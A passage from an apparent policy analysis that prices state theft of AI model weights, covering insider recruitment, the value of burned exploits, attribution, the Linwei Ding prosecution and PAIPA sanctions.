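| 15 | $3.2 million | $9.6 million |

Each change alone roughly triples the payment, and the two together raise it nearly tenfold. Reducing access may raise the payment more than estimated if the developer removes contractors and temporary staff but keeps its best-paid engineers, and less if it keeps a few overworked administrators who can reach every system.

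An attacker does not know what each person would accept. If it offers everyone $5 million, five of the 50 would be willing, based on the earlier assumption of one in ten, and recruiting one would cost about $9.5 million. Requiring two-person approval roughly doubles that to $19 million, but its greater benefit is the added risk that someone reports the attacker. If the first report ends the operation, the attacker has a 25 per cent chance of recruiting one insider but only about a 6 per cent chance of recruiting two. Limiting access to 15 people also creates a slightly better than even chance that fewer than two of them would accept $5 million.

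These figures are based on the assumption that the two insiders decide independently, which may not be true. Friends or relatives had brought in 11 of the 27 recruits in Herbig's recent group. An insider who knows which colleague is in debt or angry can find a partner more cheaply and safely than a stranger could. The developer can make this harder by assigning approvers at random, so that nobody can choose a friend to approve their request.

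Two-person approval also works only if the second person checks what they are approving. An insider who can get a plausible request past a busy colleague doesn't need an accomplice. The rule has to cover administrators too, including those who can change the approval system or its records. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, and Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, expected that L3Harris, as a defence contractor, already had fairly strict security procedures. Williams still copied the code to a portable drive without setting off an alarm. If Trenchant had required a second person to approve every copy, Williams would have had to recruit or deceive someone.

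If the rule worked perfectly, recruiting two insiders would cost $19 million, which is nearly twice the budget of RAND's OC4 grade but only about 11 per cent of the stolen model's lowest value. Approval rules for the weights would not raise the price of research ideas. An attacker who wants ideas would also have more people to choose from, because many more than 50 employees know them.

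## Pricing access that is lost once it is discovered

The three exploits in the earlier example, priced at $700,000, could get a state into many organisations besides the AI developer. If the developer notices the break-in, the state may lose the use of them everywhere. Access that becomes worthless once discovered is called burned, and the price of an operation should account for the chance of this loss. For a state that has already paid for the exploits, this loss may be the largest cost of using them.

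### What discovery destroys

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher then at ETH Zürich, wrote in Lawfare that a victim that finds an intruder can cancel the stolen logins, patch the flaws and remove the malware. These steps usually get the intruder out, but they protect only that victim. For the exploit to stop working elsewhere, someone has to find out how the attacker got in and tell the software's maker. Hall and Rowe's *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* lists what has to happen: the target must detect the attack, find the flaw, take the attacker's code apart to learn its recognisable features, and then create and install a patch. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt the common claim that a cyberweapon works only once. An AI developer that evicts an intruder but tells no one how it got in leaves the exploit usable against the next target.

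Publication does much more damage to the attacker. In March 2026 Google's researchers exposed DarkSword, a kit for breaking into iPhones. They had reported the flaws it exploited to Apple and added its web addresses to the list browsers use to warn people about dangerous sites (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, 2026). They also published server addresses, a file fingerprint and detection rules so that any organisation could search its own systems for traces of the kit.

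Some of what attackers lose is cheap to replace. Censys' *What Is DarkSword?* (2026) reported that seven servers were running one of the kit's control panels on 30 July, and that five of them had not been running it a week earlier. Blocking one server does little harm to attackers who change them that often. An exploit costs more to replace, and a foothold inside another organisation may have taken months to establish.

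### When to use a tool that might not survive

In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) model how someone with a means of getting into a target's computers chooses when to use it. The means can be one exploit, a chain of them, or an insider. Using it now brings a gain but may make it unavailable later. Waiting saves it for a better occasion, but someone may find and patch the flaw in the meantime.

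Each year the owner learns the stakes, which are what it would gain by using the tool that year. It knows how often each level of stakes occurs, but not what future stakes will be. The tool's stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it now. Its persistence, *P*, is the same chance if the owner leaves it alone. Both also depend on the target, because a vigilant target notices more and a careful one patches sooner.

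The owner picks a threshold, *T*, and uses the tool only in years when the stakes are at least that high. Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the value today of a dollar next year, which Axelrod and Iliev set at 0.9. The value of holding the tool, *V*, is then:

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

In a year of use the owner collects the gain and keeps a tool that has survived with probability *S*. In a year of waiting it collects nothing and keeps a tool that has survived with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives:

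V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. In the paper's simplest example, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. If a tool has persistence 0.8 and stealth 0.4, an owner who waits for stakes of at least 4 uses it in half of all years and gains 5 on average each time, so *V* is 2.5 / (0.28 + 0.18), or 5.43. With a threshold of 3, the owner uses it in two years out of three, gains 4.5 on average each time, and *V* rises to 5.77. This is the best threshold, since *V* falls again at 2. The table shows the best policy at other levels of stealth, with persistence still at 0.8.

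| Stealth | Lowest stakes worth using the tool for | Value of holding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 4.69 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 12.50 |

Stealth and persistence both make a tool more valuable, but stealth lowers the stakes at which it is worth using, while persistence raises them. An owner can use a stealthy tool for small gains because it will probably still be available next year. If the tool is persistent, the owner can wait for higher stakes. When Axelrod and Iliev set stealth at half of persistence, a tool with persistence of 0.4 or less was worth using at any stakes, while one certain to survive until used was worth saving until the stakes reached 4.

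Whether to wait also depends on how much the stakes vary. If they are always the same, waiting gains nothing, and the owner should use the tool as soon and as often as possible. This is the case for Schechter and Smith's thief, who robs one victim after another for similar loot. If a few occasions are worth far more than the rest, the owner gains by waiting. With stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the owner of the tool in the worked example should wait for a stake of at least 8, which comes up in only half of all years.

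Real values for stealth and persistence are hard to find. For stealth, Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which the average zero-day attack lasted 312 days. For persistence, they cite evidence that outsiders rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of flaws in two browsers over three years, which would put *P* close to 1. The average exploit lives discussed earlier, 6.9 years and one year, correspond to *P* of about 0.87 and 0.37. A chain works only if every exploit in it does, so a chain of three exploits, each with a persistence of 0.87, has a persistence of about 0.66.

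### What it costs to use the tool on an AI developer

The model also gives a price for a single use. An owner who uses the tool gets the stakes plus a tool worth *wSV*, while an owner who waits keeps a tool worth *wPV*. Using it is worthwhile only if the stakes exceed the difference, *w(P − S)V*. In the die example this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so the owner uses the tool on a roll of 3 but not on a roll of 2.

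Axelrod and Iliev give the tool a single level of stealth. A state, however, can use the same exploits on a ministry that rarely checks its logs or on an AI developer that checks them constantly. Let *d* be the chance that an attack on the developer exposes a tool that would otherwise have survived the year. The least the state must expect to gain from the developer is then:

stakes needed = w × P × d × V

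Here *V* comes from the state's ordinary targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that one opportunity turns up each year and is equally likely to be worth $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, $8 million, $16 million or $32 million. Using the tool on an ordinary target exposes it a quarter of the time. If persistence is 0.8, which gives the tool an average life of about four and a half years, the state should use it only on opportunities worth at least $8 million, and the tool is worth about $25 million. If the tool lasts only a year on average, it is worth about $14 million. The table shows how much the developer has to be worth before the state should use the tool on it.

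| Chance that the attack exposes the tool | Stakes needed, 4.5-year life | Stakes needed, one-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | $4.5 million | $1.2 million |
| 50 per cent | $9.1 million | $2.3 million |
| 75 per cent | $13.6 million | $3.5 million |
| 100 per cent | $18.2 million | $4.7 million |

A developer that raises its chance of exposing an attack from 25 to 75 per cent triples the gain the state needs to justify attacking. That could protect targets worth less than the model's weights. If its tool had the longer life, a state that expected to gain $10 million from reading the developer's internal messages would attack at a 50 per cent chance of exposure but not at 75 per cent. Better detection would not protect the weights, because even certain exposure costs the state only $18.2 million, about 11 per cent of the lowest value calculated earlier for the stolen model.

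When exploits have shorter lives, the stakes needed to justify using one fall by about three quarters. Axelrod and Iliev argued in 2014 that a growing market for zero-days would lead more people to search for flaws, which would lower persistence and make owners use their tools sooner, for smaller gains. AI systems that find flaws should have the same effect, which partly offsets the higher replacement costs estimated earlier.

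### The cost of a replacement

A state that can replace a discovered tool loses less than these figures imply. In the example, the chain brings in about $9.3 million a year on average. If the state can buy a replacement for $700,000 within three months, it loses that sum plus about $2.3 million in missed opportunities, for a total of about $3 million instead of $18.2 million. If it can build the replacement with AI for $84,000, nearly all of its loss comes from the delay.

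In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers and means these weapons need to be funded differently from conventional ones. The replacement figures fit that view. A state with a steady supply of new exploits can lose some and replace them, while a small state with a single exploit chain has to treat it as irreplaceable. Smeets adds that a weapon's lifespan depends on the attacker and the defender as well as on the flaw, the access and the malicious code.

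Replacing its exploits doesn't restore the access the state loses at other organisations. Suppose the state is using the same malware inside 20 other organisations, each worth $2 million to it, and that 30 per cent of them find the malware once someone publishes its traces (invented figures again). The state loses another $12 million, four times what it lost on the exploits. An AI developer that shares what it finds with other victims and with security companies can therefore impose a much larger cost than one that only cleans its own network.

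A careful state would attack the developer with malware and servers that it uses nowhere else. It would have to pay for a separate set, but it would lose only that set if the attack were discovered. An estimate should include either the price of separate tools or the risk of losing shared ones.

### How states have timed their attacks

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four cases. In their account, Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was unlikely to remain usable for long because it depended on four zero-days, and it was hard to notice, avoiding detection for 17 months. Delaying Iran's nuclear programme was also worth most before Iran could build a weapon. All three factors favoured using the worm early, as its designers did. By contrast, Axelrod and Iliev thought China had acted too soon in 2010 when it cut off exports of rare-earth metals during a dispute with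 Japan, since importers responded by investing in other suppliers and China could not use the same threat again.

Chinese industrial espionage is the case closest to the theft of AI technology, but it gives the weakest support for the idea that states save their tools. Victims often discovered these operations, yet the operations continued in years when nothing special was at stake. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its tools to expire soon, or expected many victims not to notice, since some had not noticed for several years. Either explanation fits the model, but so would almost any behaviour if the observer can choose *S* and *P* afterwards. The case does show that many targets had not patched flaws that were already public, so the attackers often had no secret tool to lose.

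The Microsoft Exchange attacks of early 2021 are a better test because the tool's expected life changed during the campaign. A group that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state had been quietly using several zero-days in the email software against selected victims. In the last days of February it began breaking into servers on a huge scale, and on 2 March Microsoft released the patches. Nobody has proved that the attackers knew a patch was coming. If they did, their behaviour fits the model, in which the stakes needed to justify using a tool fall to zero as its persistence does, so the owner should use it on everyone at once.

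A state no longer has a reason to spare a target once it learns that someone has reported the flaw, so the exploit may be most dangerous in the days before the patch comes out. A developer can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet, but it can make sure that exploiting one network device isn't enough to reach the weights.

Years without a known attack are weak evidence that a developer is secure. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low, because an attacker may be saving its tools for when the stakes are higher. For an AI developer, that may be the month it finishes training a model far ahead of its competitors'.

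### Tools that kept working after exposure

The model treats a tool as either working or lost, but several well-known tools stayed useful for years after they became public. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that researchers widely attribute to the NSA. In March 2017 Microsoft patched the Windows flaw used by EternalBlue, the best known of these tools, and the group released the tool in April. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to unpatched computers around the world. The leak ended the agency's exclusive use of the tool and gave it to criminals and other states for free. Persistence therefore has to include the risk of leaks as well as rediscovery.

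Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone kit with 23 exploits in five complete chains. In February 2025 Google caught a customer of a surveillance company using part of it, including an exploit for a flaw that Apple had fixed 13 months earlier. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used the same kit against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google couldn't tell how the kit had changed hands but suspected an active market in "second hand" exploits.

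DarkSword spread even further. It combined six flaws to take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7, and from November 2025 Google saw several unconnected groups use it in attacks in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026) reports that Apple fixed the six flaws between July 2025 and February 2026. The suspected Russian group was still using the kit in March. Soon after Google exposed it that month, someone published a version on GitHub. CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* reported that up to a quarter of all iPhones still ran iOS 18.

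The kit remained useful to attackers long after exposure had destroyed its price. Crowdfense had offered up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain in 2024, and now anyone could download one free. By the end of July, Censys had identified at least seven unrelated operators of the kit. Antoniuk (2026), in *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit*, reported that in September a Ukrainian government agency listed it among the tools that attackers were using against the country's soldiers and officials. In October, Jungco (2026), in *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data*, described a new version that can also accept remote commands.

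A burned tool may still work on some targets, so an estimator should count only the value that exposure removes. If the tool still works on a quarter of the state's other targets, the largest loss in the table falls from $18.2 million to about $13.6 million. The allowance should usually be smaller, because a state could often have reached the targets that install updates late with an old exploit. Against organisations that patch quickly, the exposed tool is useless within days or weeks. Prompt patching therefore leaves a developer with little to fear from DarkSword, and without it the developer can't expect the risk of burning access to deter attackers.

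### One success is enough

The strongest reason to doubt that attackers' fear of losing a tool protects model weights is that a thief needs to steal the weights only once. Discovery can end a wiretap or a foothold in a ministry and cut off the information it would have produced later, but it can't take back a file the thief has already copied. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, too, an attacker should use the tool whenever the stakes are high enough. They interpret Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco this way. The attackers made mistakes that suggested haste, and the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days, but Iran presumably thought a quick response to Stuxnet was worth it.

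Smeets suggests that the short life of cyberweapons may explain why states have deployed so few of them compared with spying tools. Stealing model weights is spying, so this short life should deter it less.

In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer argues that hacking operations face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of their effects and control over the target's systems, so an attacker who gains more of one tends to lose some of the other two. He tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine. His argument excludes operations that only collect information and covers those that manipulate, disrupt or damage systems. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer had ignored several factors in judging such operations to be of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent, because they always depend on secrecy.

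Part of this reasoning also applies to theft. A thief rushing to copy a model before it goes out of date has to move more data each day, and large transfers are easier to notice. The thief also has to stay hidden until the copy is complete, so success depends on how long the copying takes.

If the developer limits outgoing data as described earlier, copying the weights takes about 230 days. If the developer also has a 1 per cent chance each day of noticing the theft, the thief finishes undetected only about 10 per cent of the time. If the daily chance is 0.5 per cent, the thief finishes undetected about 32 per cent of the time. Without the limit, a thief who could copy the weights in a day would succeed 99 per cent of the time at a 1 per cent daily chance of detection, regardless of how much it valued its tools.

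In the slow case with a 1 per cent chance, about nine attempts fail for every one that succeeds, and each fails because the developer discovers the intruder. If each discovery costs the state a tool it values at $18.2 million, nine failures cost about $164 million, nearly the lowest estimate of the stolen model's value. They would also take nearly two years, at an average of about 75 days each. These figures assume that the developer removes the intruder completely every time, and that the state starts again with tools the developer does not recognise.

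The total depends on what a replacement costs. A state that can buy the three exploits again for $700,000 spends $6.3 million on nine failures, not counting the delay, and a state that can make them with AI spends less than $1 million. Insiders are harder to replace. At the earlier estimate of $9.5 million per recruit, nine discovered insiders would cost about $86 million, and each discovery would probably make the next recruit harder to find.

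## Counting attribution and indictment as costs

A developer that discovers a break-in can deprive the attacker of its tools without knowing who the attacker is. If investigators can also name the state responsible or charge the people who did the work, the attacker's costs rise further. Either result requires several more steps, and an investigation can fail at any of them.

### From discovery to conviction

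| Step | Evidence needed | What the thief may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering the theft | Logs, a tip, or stolen files turning up elsewhere | Exploits, servers and access |
| Identifying who did it | Traces shared with earlier attacks, or account and device records | An insider's job; methods that others can now recognise |
| Naming a state | Signs that a government ordered the theft, paid for it or knew of it | Diplomatic goodwill |
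| Charging a person | Evidence for each part of the offence that prosecutors can use in court | Safe travel, reputation and future employers |
| Convicting them | The defendant in the courtroom and proof beyond reasonable doubt | Freedom, money and a career |

Traces such as malware and server addresses can link two break-ins to the same tools but not to the same group, because tools pass from one group to another, as the iPhone kit Coruna did.

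Showing that a government was behind a group takes other evidence, such as contracts, payments or messages between hackers and officials. The American agencies that accused six Chinese firms of distillation presented no direct evidence of this kind.

A government can publicly blame a state and keep the supporting intelligence secret, but prosecutors have to show their evidence to a jury and let the defence challenge it, which may reveal how investigators got it. An intelligence agency that is still watching the hackers may therefore prefer no charges. The victim may not want them either, because a trial publicises its security failures.

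### Charges against people and companies abroad

American courts do not normally try defendants who have never appeared before them, and China does not hand over its own citizens to the United States. A Chinese officer facing American charges therefore risks arrest only by travelling to a country that would extradite them. The charge still rules out holidays, study and work in many places. But officers can keep hacking from home, and their government can replace anyone who becomes less useful after being publicly identified.

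Charging a state-owned company is not much easier. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the law firm Sidley, describes the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned company under the US Economic Espionage Act. In 2012 prosecutors charged the Pangang Group and three subsidiaries over the theft of DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The court repeatedly agreed with the companies that prosecutors had not delivered the summonses properly, which helped bring about a rule change in 2016. The companies then claimed immunity as arms of a foreign state. An appeals court rejected one version of this argument in 2021 and another in 2025. The trial began on 7 July 2026, and six days later the Justice Department dropped the case permanently without giving a reason.

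Walter Liew, a California engineer, allegedly recruited DuPont employees to take the secrets and held contracts worth about $28 million with the companies. He got 15 years in prison. The companies, which allegedly used the technology to design production lines, paid for their defense but suffered no criminal penalty.

The United States has also charged officials it had little hope of arresting. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The charges may have helped bring about the agreement by showing that the United States would treat commercial espionage differently from ordinary spying.

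It is harder to judge whether the agreement reduced theft. Victims can report only the break-ins they notice, so reports would fall whether Chinese hackers stole less or hid better. Google's findings on BRICKSTORM show that Chinese operators were still targeting technology companies' intellectual property a decade later. The agreement also covered only theft for commercial advantage, so a state that wanted a model for its army or intelligence service could steal it without violating the agreement.

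There is little evidence that charging foreign officials stops their governments from stealing. The defendants rarely face trial, and a state that sees no punishment may stop worrying about later indictments. But charges have other uses. An indictment can describe the hackers' methods in enough detail for other companies to look for the same traces, and the i-Soon indictment helped show a contractor's prices. The Pangang rulings will make it harder for other state-owned companies to claim immunity. These benefits do little to change a state's decision about whether to attack one very valuable target.

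### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Thieves within reach of American courts face a greater risk. The clearest AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. He did not take model weights.

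According to The Wire China, Ding carried out the theft by copying text and screenshots from Google's internal website into notes on his work laptop, then uploading them to a personal account. He began in May 2022, the month he first spoke by video to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. In June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month.

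Counts of what he took vary. Mint reports that prosecutors described more than 500 confidential files, while Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of those documents contained trade secrets.

That August the chairman asked Ding to tell Rongshu's staff about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. If he had taken only what he could remember, prosecutors would probably have had a much weaker case.

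In 2023 Ding left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, and listed a Google vice-president he had never met as a referee. Prosecutors said that Ding had created the referee's email address. In November he told an audience in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing systems as large as Google's. He had given his badge to an intern, who swiped it at Google's offices to make it look as if he was there.

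Google missed several chances to catch Ding. In early December 2023 it noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator who didn't know that Ding was in China questioned him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Google also failed to notice that his laptop was in China while his badge was in California. Its software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, and Ding's copying had removed information that the software used to flag confidential files.

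In the last days of December, about 19 months after the first upload, someone outside Google told the company about his presentation. Google suspended his access within an hour, and the FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had been more blatant than other thieves. Ding wanted investors, so he had to advertise what he could build, and the advertising gave him away. A recruit who quietly copied weights for an intelligence service would not need to advertise. Ding's arrest may therefore make insiders working for a state seem easier to catch than they are.

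### Conviction and partial acquittal

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets in March 2024. A new indictment in February 2025 raised this to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft. The espionage charge also requires proof that the thief intended or knew the crime would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

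At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. They also showed that he had planned to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government. They had no evidence that he passed the secrets to anyone or even opened the files after uploading them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), his lawyer told the jury that Ding never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts after deliberating for less than three hours. In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

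The espionage convictions were overturned because Ding uploaded the documents between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with state bodies came from the autumn of 2023. Prosecutors replied that he could have formed the plan as early as May 2022, and that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. Judge Vince Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the download was a theft.

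Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's reasons. The trial had produced no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that Ding intended to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only that Ding came to want to "make money off the Chinese government".

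According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge also found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Adams and Brown (2026), both lawyers, conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that bad timing and even ineptitude can undermine proof that a thief meant to help a foreign government. Careful spies would also be hard to convict of espionage, since they would avoid leaving a record of their instructions. Prosecutors had Ding's messages, business plans and computer logs, and still could not connect the theft to a state. An estimate should therefore give a low probability to a court connecting a theft to a state.

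### What the conviction cost him

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison for Ding, a former Google engineer (Atkins, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, 2026). His lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that his sentencing range was zero to six months because Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026).

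On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit reported that the judge thought a range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit puts the fine at $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, reported on 19 October that Ding was appealing and that the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network.

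The argument about loss would also matter if someone stole model weights. The developer would still have its model, and might struggle to prove a financial loss even if the theft saved a rival state several months of work. If courts tie sentences to provable losses, the punishment could be much lighter than the harm suggests.

Sentences in other trade-secret cases vary widely. The Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison* concerns Peter Kim, who consulted Broadcom's secrets while working for a Chinese start-up. The department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* concerns Anthony Levandowski, who stole from Google's self-driving car project. Chenguang Gong got 46 months for taking technology that included systems for detecting missile launches, according to the Justice Department. Including those of Ding, Liew and Peter Williams,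 who got 87 months for selling Trenchant's exploits, the six sentences range from eight months to 15 years. Half are 18 months or less, but these are cases that drew attention, not a random sample.

The maximum sentence is therefore a poor guide. Take the researcher from the earlier example, who earns $1 million a year, values a year of freedom at $1 million and would lose another $5 million in later earnings. A 15-year prison sentence would cost them $35 million. A sentence like Ding's would cost them about $7.2 million, including $200,000 in restitution and fines. With the same 20 per cent chance of conviction, the lowest payment they would accept is $7 million if they expected the 15-year sentence and about $1.4 million if they expected one like Ding's.

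The researcher still loses a great deal under the shorter sentence because most of the loss comes from the damaged career. Ding's lawyers told the judge that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, that Zhisuan was defunct, and that he might have to leave the United States. But an insider who already plans to emigrate may care little about losing an American career. That person would mainly lose time in prison, and can avoid that by leaving before anyone notices the theft.

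The date of discovery may therefore matter more than the length of the sentence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insider has a 60 per cent chance of conviction if the developer discovers the theft before the insider leaves the country and 2 per cent otherwise. If the developer discovers a quarter of thefts in time, the chance of conviction is 16.5 per cent, and the researcher facing a one-year sentence would expect to lose about $1.2 million. If it discovers half in time, the chance is 31 per cent and the expected loss is about $2.2 million. Doubling the sentence to two years without improving discovery would add only about $330,000 to the original $1.2 million.

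### Putting the risk into an estimate

An estimate should price the risk separately for the state, any contractor it hires and the insider. Let *n*, *c* and *v* be the chances that a theft ends with a party being publicly named, charged and convicted. Let *N*, *C* and *V* be the extra loss that each outcome brings. The expected cost to that party is then:

expected cost = nN + cC + vV

The loss of exploits and other tools does not belong here because the price of burned access already includes it. The chances and losses in the table are invented, except the researcher's $7.2 million loss on conviction, which comes from the example above. For an insider, being named means the employer identifies and dismisses them.

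| Party | Named | Charged | Convicted | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 20% chance of losing $20 million | 10% chance of losing $1 million | No realistic chance | $4.1 million |
| Contractor | 15% chance of losing $2 million | 10% chance of losing $3 million | 1% chance of losing $10 million | $700,000 |
| Insider | 30% chance of losing $1 million | 25% chance of losing $1 million | 20% chance of losing $7.2 million | $2 million |

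The state's expected cost is the largest in dollars but the smallest relative to its potential gain, at about 2.5 per cent of $167 million, the lowest value calculated earlier for the stolen model. If the contractor expects a $2 million profit from the job, its expected cost is 35 per cent of that profit. The insider's expected cost is 40 per cent of a $5 million payment.

Attribution and indictment hurt a state mainly by naming it as the attacker, which governments can usually tolerate. Officials who approved the theft stay in office, and other countries may already assume that the state spies on them. The victim's government also has to weigh any response against trade and its other business with that state. A contractor's staff can no longer travel safely, and the company may lose foreign customers, but its main customer may be the government that ordered the work. The insider is the easiest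 of the three to arrest because they usually live in the victim's country and work for the victim.

The state pays for some of the others' risk, because a contractor will charge more for dangerous work and an insider will want a larger payment. An estimator who has already included the insider's $5 million would count the $2 million twice by adding it separately. The same applies to the contractor if its fee reflects the risk. Only the state's own $4.1 million is always an extra cost.

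Suppose the risk of being named is all that deters the state from stealing a model worth $167 million. The penalty for being named would then have to be about $835 million if the chance of being named is 20 per cent, or $334 million if it is 50 per cent. A rival that already has poor relations with the victim's government may have little left to lose, but an ally that relies on that government for weapons or intelligence has much more. If being named would cost the ally $1 billion, a 20 per cent chance gives an expected cost of $200 million, which is more than the model is worth to it.

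## Counting sanctions as a cost

The trial judge found too little evidence that Linwei Ding had meant to help the Chinese government, but in October 2026 the American government sanctioned the companies linked to him. Sanctions forbid a country's people, companies and banks from dealing with a named person or organisation, and they do not require a trial. Officials decide whom to list using evidence they can keep secret, and the penalties usually start at once. A listed company can ask to be removed from the list or sue, but the penalties stay in force in the meantime.

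Sanctions also reach parties that prosecutors can't. A foreign company that funds a thief or buys stolen files may never appear in an American court, and prosecutors may be unable to prove that it committed a crime. But sanctions can't send anyone to prison, and they do little harm to a target that needs nothing from the country imposing them.

### What PAIPA allows

The American law written for this purpose is the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), or PAIPA. It covers thefts of American trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023, the day it became law. The theft must be "significant", a word the Act doesn't define. It must also have contributed to a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy or the economy, or be reasonably likely to cause one. The president can list any foreign person or company that:

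- knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it, including those who should have known about it;
- gave the theft significant support, such as money, technology or services;
- acts for, or is under the control of, someone who meets either of those tests;
- is the chief executive or a director of a company that stole, benefited or gave support.

None of these grounds requires a link to a foreign government. The Act excludes anyone in the United States, so the president could not have used it against Ding or Peter Williams while they were there. In both cases, the insider faced prosecution and the foreign companies faced sanctions.

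The president must impose at least five of twelve possible penalties on a listed company. The penalties include freezing the company's assets, stopping its bank transfers and currency exchange where American law applies, and banning large American loans or investments. The president can also put the company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. Listed individuals lose access to their American assets and can't enter the country. The president can waive the penalties in the national interest, but must give Congress the reasons within 15 days. The Act exempts imports of goods, which helps a manufacturer more than an AI company that sells software and services. The Act expires in January 2030.

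In *Open Questions Add Uncertainty to Scope and Impact* (2023), the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the law's effect would depend heavily on how the executive branch settled questions Congress had left open. The government did not list anyone under the law for the next three years.

### Operation Zero

The State Department made the first listing on 24 February 2026, the day a judge sentenced Williams. It listed Operation Zero, the Russian exploit broker that had bought his stolen code; its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk; and Special Technology Services, a company Zelenyuk had set up in the United Arab Emirates. According to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Zelenyuk expected the company to do business in Asia and the Middle East, and probably also wanted to use it to get around American sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

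The Treasury listed the same three that day under an older order against cyberattacks. It also listed four others, including Zelenyuk's assistant and an alleged member of the Trickbot criminal gang, according to The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools*. The listings froze the American assets of all seven and barred Americans from dealing with them. Most of the damage to Operation Zero would therefore have happened without PAIPA.

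The listing matters more as a precedent. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) points out that the government used the law against a broker that bought and resold stolen technology, and did not limit it to the thief. It advises companies to check that technology they buy isn't stolen, and suggests that victims ask the government to consider a listing, although PAIPA gives them no formal way to do so. An AI developer that can identify who bought its secrets could make the same request.

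### Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

The government used PAIPA for the second time on 19 October 2026, against five Chinese entities. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the State Department listed Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, for taking part in or benefiting from the theft, and the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus for supporting it. It also listed two MiraclePlus funds, and a company that one of them owned, because of their ties to MiraclePlus.

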